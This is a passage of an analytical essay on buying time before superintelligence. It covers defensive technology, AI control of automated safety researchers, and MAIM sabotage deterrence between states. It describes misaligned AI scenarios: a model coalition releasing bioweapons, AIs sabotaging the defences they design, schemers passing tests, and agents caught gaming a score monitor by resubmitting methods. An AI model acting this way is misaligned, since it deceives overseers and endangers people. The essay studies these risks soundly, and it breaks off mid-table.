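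A temporary head start could most plausibly become a lasting advantage in software. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that an AI that finds flaws is very dangerous if only attackers have it, but once everybody has it, developers will run it before they release their software, leaving nothing for attackers with the same tool to find. The essay *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* likewise expects AI and mathematical proofs of correctness to make hacking prohibitively hard, though not impossible.

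This seems right for a small program that rarely changes. But the proof covers only what somebody thought to specify, and Buterin accepts that flaws will remain where it is hard to say exactly what people want the software to do. He also expects companies to use much of the gain to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither problem has to affect the few systems that keep people alive. His main evidence that flaws are becoming rarer is a trend line from an AI-generated survey, which is weak support. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

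Defense is harder in biology. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because attacking with some emerging technologies, including biological weapons, seems much easier than defending against them. Buterin replies that people can block the spread of disease in general without preparing for each pathogen. He guesses that better air quality would cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine another threefold, and strengthening the immune system in the airways another 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

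One measles case infects about 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction in transmission would just about stop measles, but a tenfold reduction would not. The estimate assumes that nearly everyone has the defences. If half of all transmission still happened in rooms with ordinary air, the fourfold reduction would shrink to 1.6-fold and the total to about sevenfold, and each measles case would still infect about two others. Someone designing a weapon could also choose a pathogen that spreads better than measles or does not travel through the air.

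Buterin's reply is still important because it presents the problem as an enormous building project rather than the impossible task of countering every conceivable germ. It does not show that defence is easier than attack, since an attacker needs only one pathogen while defenders have to refit schools, offices and trains all over the world. But the same filters also prevent colds and flu, so people have a reason to pay for them even if no attack ever comes.

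In an interview, Buterin argued that attackers can have the advantage in one area without defence failing overall, because strength in another area can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, but he doubts that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. One reader asked how secure software would protect anybody from a plague, and pointed out that nuclear weapons overwhelmingly favour attackers in physical warfare. The reader's objection is stronger, because one undefended area is enough for extinction, even if an average across areas may predict who wins wars.

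Past inventions seem to have upset the balance between attack and defence less than one might expect. One proposed explanation is that attackers need defences too. An invader has to hold the land he takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out of his own computers. This would be somewhat reassuring about ordinary criminals and governments, but not about a person who releases a plague to kill everyone, because he has nothing he needs to defend.

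Nobody can be sure that a defensive advantage will last. Bostrom imagined a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but before anyone had done the physics, nobody could be sure that a bomb would be so expensive. A future discovery could lead to a weapon that is cheaper and just as destructive. People in 2200 would also have to keep choosing protective technologies over profitable dangerous ones, and they may not share the values of whoever started the defensive effort. Defence could therefore be an end state in principle, but its supporters would have trouble knowing that they had reached it.

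### When the attacker is the most capable AI

So far the defenders have had the better AI, and the danger has come from people with older models. A misaligned frontier model has the newest capabilities itself, while everyone else is at least four months behind, so the window that protects people from misuse works against them.

Buterin addresses this harder case in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, misaligned AIs gain the trust of governments and merge into a system called Consensus-1, which in 2030 spreads a dozen silent biological weapons, then triggers them all at once. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second strongest should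 be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

His defence works only if Consensus-1 does not control every local police force and health authority, cannot hack all their systems at once, and is not so persuasive that nobody tries to resist. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI that is loyal to them. A superintelligence would then be trying to persuade a person who has the help of a slightly weaker superintelligence.

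Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that in that ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The objection is serious because much of the defence depends on first solving at least part of the alignment problem. Another participant in the discussion added that if the best AIs all belong to the same coalition, they will also design the defences, and can do a poor job on whichever ones matter.

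Tom Davidson, who also writes about AI risk, thought people might catch this sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against the AI, and the company could train it to do better. Kokotajlo expected the AI to fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it, and he expected staff to disagree about whether this was sinister. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences. Comparing lists seems most useful for defences that human experts already understand, such as air filters, and least useful for those only a superintelligence could think of.

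The two also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that well-behaved AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of alignment to delay a careful company by more than that. Davidson answered that six months matters little if installing physical defences and taking over the world both take years. He saw this as a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project, because if they stayed separate, one that had solved alignment could help defend against the others. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, warned that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they might cooperate against humanity and share the gains.

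Defences that people install beforehand are more reliable because they don't depend on an AI's loyalty. An air filter already in the wall works equally well whether a terrorist or an AI released the virus. But it blocks only one route of attack, and a superintelligence would look for others, possibly finding some that nobody has thought of.

Buterin hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he does not claim that people would win such a war. Kokotajlo agreed that a real attack would probably be messier than his scenario, but still thought humanity's position would be grim. Deterrence would also leave the misaligned AI in place, free to wait until it is stronger or the defences have decayed. It would buy time, perhaps a lot of it, but people would depend on it until they had an aligned AI strong enough to protect them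 or some way to remove the misaligned one.

Kokotajlo and Buterin would both rather have more time before superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo wants governments to regulate AGI together. He thinks AI generally favours attack over defence, but that international coordination could still work. Buterin is much more hopeful about defence, but he also thinks superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in 3, and less risky still in 30. He favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and notes that many of the secure hardware technologies needed for defence would also help inspectors enforce it.

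## AI systems that do safety research under safeguards

Learning how to build an aligned AI that could replace a misaligned one may take far more research than today's few alignment researchers can do. AI systems might do most of this research, but developers may not fully trust the first systems capable of it. AI control is the attempt to get useful work from such systems by limiting what they can do and monitoring them closely enough that they could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried.

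Supporters of this strategy claim that it can work for a limited range of capability. The range starts where AIs can greatly speed up safety research and ends where no safeguards that people could build would hold them. Carlsmith calls this range a "sweet spot". He thinks limiting an AI's options is most promising before superintelligence, because a superintelligence could use strategies that humans would neither think of in advance nor recognise at the time. He expects that by the time anybody builds one, developers will also need a mature science of shaping what AIs want. The upper limit may also come early, because an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven, and one that seems roughly human could still find a strategy that people can't detect.

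Control makes it safer for developers to stay within a dangerous range of capability but, unlike a halt, does not stop AI development. Developers have to use their time in that range to make the next systems trustworthy. If they move to more capable systems too soon, they lose the protection of the safeguards before they have anything to replace it.

### From supervised work to trusted advisers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, described one way out of this range in 2024, when he commented on a checklist by Anthropic's Sam Bowman of what a leading AI company has to get right. Greenblatt read the checklist as ending with the company solving alignment perfectly and handing things over to the government. He saw few plausible routes to a perfect solution, and feared that after the handover the government would build far more powerful AI as fast as it could.

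His own plan begins with AIs about as capable as human experts, working under control. Developers would put a huge amount of this labour into safety research. They would also use it to buy more time. For example, the AIs could produce convincing demonstrations of the dangers and better ways to monitor data centres, which would make an international agreement easier to reach and enforce.

The research would aim to build AI advisers that people could safely defer to, even on hard questions whose answers nobody can check. The advisers would have to outperform top human experts overall, ideally through greater speed and knowledge rather than greater intelligence. Humans would then no longer need to do the safety research. The advisers might recommend further delay, a different approach to building AI, or running human minds as software. They might also work out how to align a superintelligence,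 and they would help decide whether and when to build much more capable systems. This plan extends Wei Dai's Research Assistant story beyond where he ended it.

Greenblatt wanted more than three years between the arrival of these advisers and the point when competition would force somebody to build substantially superhuman systems. He also thought people should by default wait perhaps five years or more between the first AIs that can replace humans in all remote work and wildly superhuman AI. Control provides neither delay by itself, so this way of buying time depends on another strategy, such as a treaty, to hold back the competition.

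Greenblatt goes into more detail in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which is mainly about developers in a hurry. He defines deferring as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. People could hand over some of these tasks before others. For example, if the AIs were trustworthy researchers but poor strategists, humans could keep making the strategic decisions for a while.

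The first advisers would only have to be good enough to make their successors wiser and more trustworthy, and each generation would then do the same for the next. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but unsure how hard it is to build advisers good enough to start the process. If it can't happen, people would need an alternative, such as a pause of several decades in which humans do the research, and he expects that to be harder to bring about.

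He thinks that, given a good start, the advisers would have a more than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a lead of only about a month. A month is far less than three years, but it is only what the advisers would need at first, because they could use it to gain more time. He also thinks AIs at the level of top experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times, each of them could do two and a half years of thinking in a month and 90 years of thinking in three years, though many experiments would take as long as ever. The estimate assumes a good start, and he says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks.

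Control can therefore end only when people have good reason to trust the AI advisers, and they have to establish this without being able to check the advisers' hardest work. One proposed test is to train an AI on data that leaves out a year of safety research and see whether it can rediscover the results. This would test the AI's ability, but it is much harder to show that a capable adviser is also honest.

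### Research that only looks right

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks work on control mostly addresses the wrong danger. He considers 2–20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early human-level systems successfully scheme against their developers. But he expects most of the risk to come from the superintelligence that follows, and the early systems reduce that risk only if their research is right.

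In the path to disaster that he considers most typical, a developer asks an AI that is not scheming how to align a superintelligence, and it gives an answer that looks good but is wrong. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, and the developer's staff have only worked on aligning weaker systems, so they do not notice the mistake. They believe they have solved the problem and go ahead.

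The survival model shows how much this matters. In the model, people now have to survive the period of early AI and then the arrival of superintelligence. The figures are again illustrative.

| Case | Risk from early AI | Risk from superintelligence | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards and no useful research | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| Safeguards, but no useful research | 2% | 60% | about 39% |
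| Safeguards and sound research | 2% | 30% | about 69% |
| Safeguards and a false solution that makes people less careful | 2% | 70% | about 29% |

Safeguards alone add only about three percentage points, and nearly all the benefit comes from sound research. A convincing but false solution leaves people worse off than having no safeguards.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry. Like Wentworth, they set scheming aside. Training rewards AIs for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the judges miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers would not think to look for. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but in alignment people may discover it only after they have released a misaligned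 AI.

Even when every paper is correct, people can reach a false conclusion by combining the results wrongly. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be scheming or honest, and a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests that an honest system always passes. If the tests are independent, a system that passes all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would let a schemer pass them all, that chance rises to about 17%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI do the research, because the copies share their training.

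Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, was not persuaded by Wentworth. He thought that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was valuable whatever happened later, and that the objection was no reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. Another participant added that preventing early disasters should keep the world more stable and leave more time to solve alignment. Somebody else worried that safeguards could leave everyone complacent until a system was strong enough to break through, because they would prevent the small disasters that might frighten people into taking alignment seriously. That could happen, but it would be hard to defend a policy of letting AIs cause disasters so that people learn from them.

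Another reply was that humans can set the research agenda. They could have an AI help with projects they already understand, instead of telling it to solve alignment and then doing what it says. This should make a false solution easier to catch. A critic answered that human researchers are not remotely on track to align a superintelligence within ten years, so the AIs would have to supply the new ideas. The critic added that telling AIs to work out what happens inside AI models is hardly more specific than telling them to solve alignment.

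Greenblatt replied that humans do not have to get that far and need only trustworthy advisers of roughly human ability. He thinks existing lines of research could make such advisers substantially more likely. Building them is a much smaller task, and this is the best answer to Wentworth. But developers could still misjudge whether the advisers are trustworthy, and that mistake would affect everything the advisers did afterwards.

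The same supervised AIs can also speed up capabilities research. One critic argued that without some kind of pause, control would do nothing to help alignment research catch up. A defender of control replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control is not meant to be a complete plan. That reply concedes the main point, that somebody has to decide to use the AIs' work for safety and then wait for the results.

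### What automated researchers have managed so far

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well AIs do this kind of work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an Anthropic study of ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared what they learned.

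Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests and threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model to copy a stronger one.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The top-scoring methods also improved the models' results on tests the agents had not known about, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the faults did not disappear. In two comparison runs on the fault of agreeing with mistaken users, the complete set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

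Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea for each one after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, new agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is only weak evidence against having humans set the agenda, because humans had already decided which faults to fix and how to measure them.

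A smaller experiment resembles the part of Greenblatt's plan in which AIs improve their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt scored 65% in an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

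A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The approach requires a fault that people can already measure, and Wentworth is worried about faults that they can't measure.

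Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no ready-made score. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in the data fed to a certain type of model. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and access to chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper.

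Both rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question, and it failed in much the same way.

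Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the test. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

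The rejections are reassuring in one respect, because Wentworth fears research that is wrong but convincing, and these papers did not convince their graders. The agents also reported their negative results honestly. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and nobody has comparable experience with aligning a superintelligence.

The agents did well when they had a score to improve but were bad at judging for themselves what was worth doing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that capabilities research usually has clear measures of success, while alignment research depends much more on judgement. If so, AI labour may speed up capabilities before it helps much with the hardest parts of alignment, and developers who rely on it will need more time than its successes so far suggest.

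## Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

A rival government might force AI developers to slow down, which could give them more time for alignment research even if they never chose it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to manage such coercion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

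### Who threatens whom, and over what

A state with the world's only superintelligence might design new weapons faster than others could respond, and perhaps find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its rivals as much as itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect other powerful states to sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeds. The main rivals are the United States and China, which each threaten the other's projects and fear for their own. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that Russia may have even more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

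The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research by themselves and build their own successors. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing such research. He expects a recursion to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

The rival would start with mild measures and escalate if they failed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal, describes steps that run from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The other side has a chance to back down at each step. If the threat works, nobody takes any of these steps, because each government expects to lose a forbidden project before it benefits from it. Both can continue with ordinary AI in the meantime.

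Supporters of MAIM think that much of this threat already exists. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies also had lax security at the time. But a threat that exists by default may be badly organised, so Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss what they would not tolerate, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance. The original proposal also favours building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

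### What the time is for

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end in a slow recursion that several countries jointly supervise and benefit from, rather than last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope to hold off dangerous development "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence whose stability they can verify. The supervised recursion resembles the international project that might follow MIRI's halt, though rivals would reach it through threats of sabotage.

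The standoff itself produces no alignment research. Delaney calculates the value of a successful standoff as the probability that people solve alignment in the time it buys, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. If the extra years don't make people more likely to solve alignment, the standoff may still prevent one country from dominating the other, but superintelligence will be just as dangerous when it arrives.

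The threats may do more to secure inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that the prospect of losing their data centres is one. MIRI finds this circular, because a government would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it could not tell when its rival had done anything that deserved sabotage. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

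Barnett and Scher analyse a similar future, which they call Threat of Sabotage, in which AI develops slowly because countries interfere with one another's projects or threaten to. They rate its risk of war as high, its risks of loss of control and of locking in bad values or a bad regime as medium, and its risk of misuse as low. It needs much less cooperation than their halt but is more dangerous. They ask how countries could get from there to a verified agreement, and suggest looking at credible promises of non-aggression and ways to share the benefits of AI. Both suggestions make sense, because a government that fears its rival needs some assurance about what will happen after it lets inspectors in.

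### Seeing a project and being able to reach it

Barnett and Scher think the standoff is stable only while countries can see one another's projects well and have a good chance of disrupting them. A project therefore has to keep its models away from terrorists and other non-state actors while leaving foreign governments able to watch and sabotage the project. For this reason, Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies.

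That leaves a narrow range to aim for. A security weakness that a foreign intelligence service can use may also let skilled criminals in or a misaligned AI out. OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 closing such weaknesses, for good reasons, and probably made sabotage harder too. Foreign spies who got in could also steal the leading methods to speed up their own country's work. One defender of MAIM counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft does make dominance less likely, but it also puts a dangerous model in more hands, which works against the delay.

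Even good spies may misunderstand what they find. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares an attack, but China is only building a national cloud computing service. Spies could also make the opposite mistake, counting chips and missing a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

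A made-up example shows how often a careful government might be wrong. Suppose its rival attempts a recursion in one year out of 20. The government's intelligence service raises the alarm in 90% of those years, and raises it by mistake in 10% of the others. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and over ten years there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The government could demand stronger evidence before attacking, but then it would miss more real attempts.

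Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's inspections and talks would help. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, though it doesn't show that the information would become good enough for the threats to work.

A government that correctly identifies a forbidden project still has to stop it. Developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a model if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. The critique adds that in strategy games about advanced AI, players on the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other, which usually slows both projects without stopping them. That would be a decent result for somebody who only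 wants time, but a state that expects to lose a few months and then carry on has little reason to obey the threat.

Governments could also make their projects harder to hit by moving data centres underground or spreading a training run over many sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI tools could help with verification once development needs less centralized computing, but nobody has built them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with ballistic attacks, a dangerously unstable situation. It considers deterrence a plausible way to slow AI, but not to halt it permanently.

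Delaney thinks hardening would at least be slow and expensive, so a state that tried it might give its rival time to catch up. The attempt would also be a warning. The defender of MAIM who counts model theft as sabotage also suggests that states which value the standoff might agree to keep their computing in a few large, vulnerable places even after they no longer need to. Two governments could conceivably agree to that, but they would have to trust each other not to build a hidden site as well.

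### A line that a rival can approach by degrees

A ban on fully autonomous AI research would still allow a lot of automation. If AIs did 90% of a project's research instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, the project would move ten times as fast. At 95% it would move 20 times as fast, and its owners could still truthfully say that people were involved. Real gains would be smaller, because AIs take time too and experiments need chips. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a salami-slicing problem. Each step is too small to justify an attack, and there is never an unmistakable event like a missile launch.

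Deterrence depends heavily on whether a superintelligence project looks different from ordinary AI development. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a project would be highly distinguishable from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They say inspection has historically worked under those conditions. MIRI disagrees, arguing that a company that trains a better programming model for its customers probably also gets a better AI researcher, and that it can add abilities after training that it did not foresee. Recent events favour MIRI's view. By Amodei's account, AI was already helping to build its successors in 2026, inside companies that sold the same kind of AI to the public.

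Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments can also use talks to explain what worries them, and mild sabotage to show that a rival has gone too far. But vagueness about the line is a bigger problem for AI, because an AI company may pass the point that matters without its own staff noticing, while everyone can tell when a power grid has gone down.

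David Abecassis of MIRI also objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years. A government that spent a month on each of four rungs of the ladder would finish in time to stop a recursion that took a year, but not one that took six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that inspections could allow states to draw the line earlier, with a wider margin for error.

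MIRI's critique recommends tying the threats to chip factories or large concentrations of computing power from the start. Spies can count buildings much more easily than they can judge how much of a company's research is automated, but everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Deterrence of this kind comes close to a halt in AI development. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, and MIRI's draft treaty allows attacks as a last resort.

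Wherever governments set the threshold for sabotage, people can still lose control of an AI below it. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026 were taking part in security tests, which no foreign government would have seen as a bid to dominate the world. A standoff over who gets superintelligence first gives states no particular reason to improve the safety of the AI they are allowed to build.

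### Whether the threat changes the decision

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it is about as badly off either way and might as well try.

The objection is strongest if the state has to give up everything. Suppose a government values being the only one with superintelligence at 100 and having a crippled AI industry at zero. The table shows the chance of successful sabotage at which racing would be no better than holding back.

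| What the government keeps by holding back | Further harm from sabotage | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 100% |
| A safe and profitable AI industry, worth 20 | None | 80% |
| The same industry, but worth 5 because it fears its rival | None | 95% |
| A safe and profitable AI industry, worth 20 | Wider attacks, costing 80 | 44% |

MAIM would forbid only recursion, so the second row describes it better than the first. Rehman's point therefore applies less to MAIM than to a threat against all AI development. But 80% is still demanding if sabotage usually causes only delay. MIRI's critique emphasises the third row. Governments that believe the first superintelligence will determine who rules the world may think that holding back means losing slowly.

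The last row shows why threats of wider harm are tempting. Specialists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes a state regret the act even if it succeeds. In its critique, MIRI expects that MAIM would need punishment, because sabotage alone cannot make the act likely enough to fail. Punishment does not need to be as certain to succeed, but it is more likely to start a war.

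That possibility also makes the threat harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state considering sabotage has to fear retaliation. The US nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that preference by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

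Hendrycks and Khoja think the threats would be useful even against a state that ignored them. The state would have to protect itself with money it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone what it intended. On this argument, MAIM buys some time even when deterrence fails, though other states might have to fight a war to get more.

Delaney's estimates are helpful because he separates the steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by his own definition, the delay requires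 only the first two steps, which gives 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that the sabotage happens and the United States also backs down. These are one person's guesses, as he says, but they suggest that a sceptic about stable deterrence should still take a forced delay seriously.

### Avoiding a preventive war

Recent work has focused on whether such threats might cause a war. Katzke and Futerman had already argued in 2024 that the usual case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone builds it. Rivals might also hope that a limited strike on data centres would not escalate into nuclear war, which would make them more likely to attack.

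Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider two possible motives for such a war, securing the advantages of AGI for oneself and denying them to a rival. MAIM is mainly about the second. Opinions about the danger vary widely, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and other work by Burdette and co-authors at the low end.

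Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. It could make public commitments that would harm its own interests if broken, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the principles its AI systems follow, or look for ways to make an attack nearly impossible. They warn that a country that becomes overwhelmingly powerful may no longer care about the consequences of breaking a promise, and that a future president may not share the intentions of the president who made the promise.

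Complete reassurance may be impossible, but Patell and Guest do not think it is always necessary. Chinese leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. If so, a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance also only has to last until the balance of power changes, for instance because China catches up.

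Other RAND researchers propose making attacks less useful. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War and proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

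The two approaches also differ in whether they would slow AI. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, so their strategy would make war less likely without delaying AI. People who worry mainly about war may find that much more attractive than MAIM. For people who think alignment needs several more years, the strategy would remove a danger of the standoff, but also the delay they want.

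### When a standoff becomes an end state

MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, though its supporters sometimes cite the success of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that survive a first strike and must know who attacked. Under MAIM, states act before their rival has the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja say they therefore need neither, and that fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a nuclear bomb. The comparison is apt in that such efforts can delay a programme for years without ending it, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

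Katzke and Bullock argue that even nuclear deterrence does not provide existential security, because it depends on leaders acting rationally, though they note that nobody has used a nuclear weapon destructively since 1945. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, since a standoff with a 1% chance of failing each year would still have had about a 44% chance of lasting from 1945 to 2026. A standoff becomes an end state only if its yearly risk is tiny or falls fast, and we can't establish that just from how long it has lasted.

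A failure of AI deterrence may be less destructive than a failure of nuclear deterrence, which may kill millions of people within hours. If a state attempts a recursion and its rivals cripple the project in time, the damage may be limited to some data centres, and the standoff can resume. States might even learn from the episode and watch one another more effectively. This outcome is possible only if the rivals detect the attempt early and the conflict doesn't escalate after the sabotage.

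An AI standoff has a much weaker physical basis than a nuclear one. Making a nuclear bomb still takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce in secret. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps halving every eight months, a project that fills 32 data centres today would fit into one after 40 months. Spies would have to find ever smaller projects, and more countries could afford one. An AI standoff would therefore have to become stricter every few years to stay equally safe, while a nuclear standoff can continue for decades with roughly the same weapons on each side.

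To last for centuries, deterrence through the threat of sabotage would need inspectors who could find small projects, limits that tightened as algorithms improved, and a reliable way to settle disputes before anyone attacked. The rivals would then have a verified agreement, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. Without such an agreement, every new leader of every major power would have to interpret ambiguous evidence correctly and resist the temptation to race or strike first.

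## Three ways to classify the five cases

The five cases overlap. Rivals who replaced their threats with a verified agreement would have something very like MIRI's halt. AI control needs a treaty or a lead to hold back competitors, and a company pause gives defenders a chance to catch up on repairs. But the cases differ greatly in how long they might last and in what has to happen before they can safely end.

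| Case | What produces the time | How long it might last | What the time is for | Exit condition | End state that needs no further solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | A treaty, inspections and limits on chips | Years, perhaps decades | Alignment research, by people or by AI | Experts agree that they can align a superintelligence | A halt that holds for centuries |
| Company pauses | A company's own decision | Days or weeks so far, though Amodei wants a year or two | Repairs, testing and some alignment research | Staff finish the repairs or, better, make a good enough safety case | None |
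| Defensive technology | The months before attackers get the newest tools | Four to seven months for each new AI capability | Installing defences | Defences are in place | Defence that still wins when both sides have the same tools |
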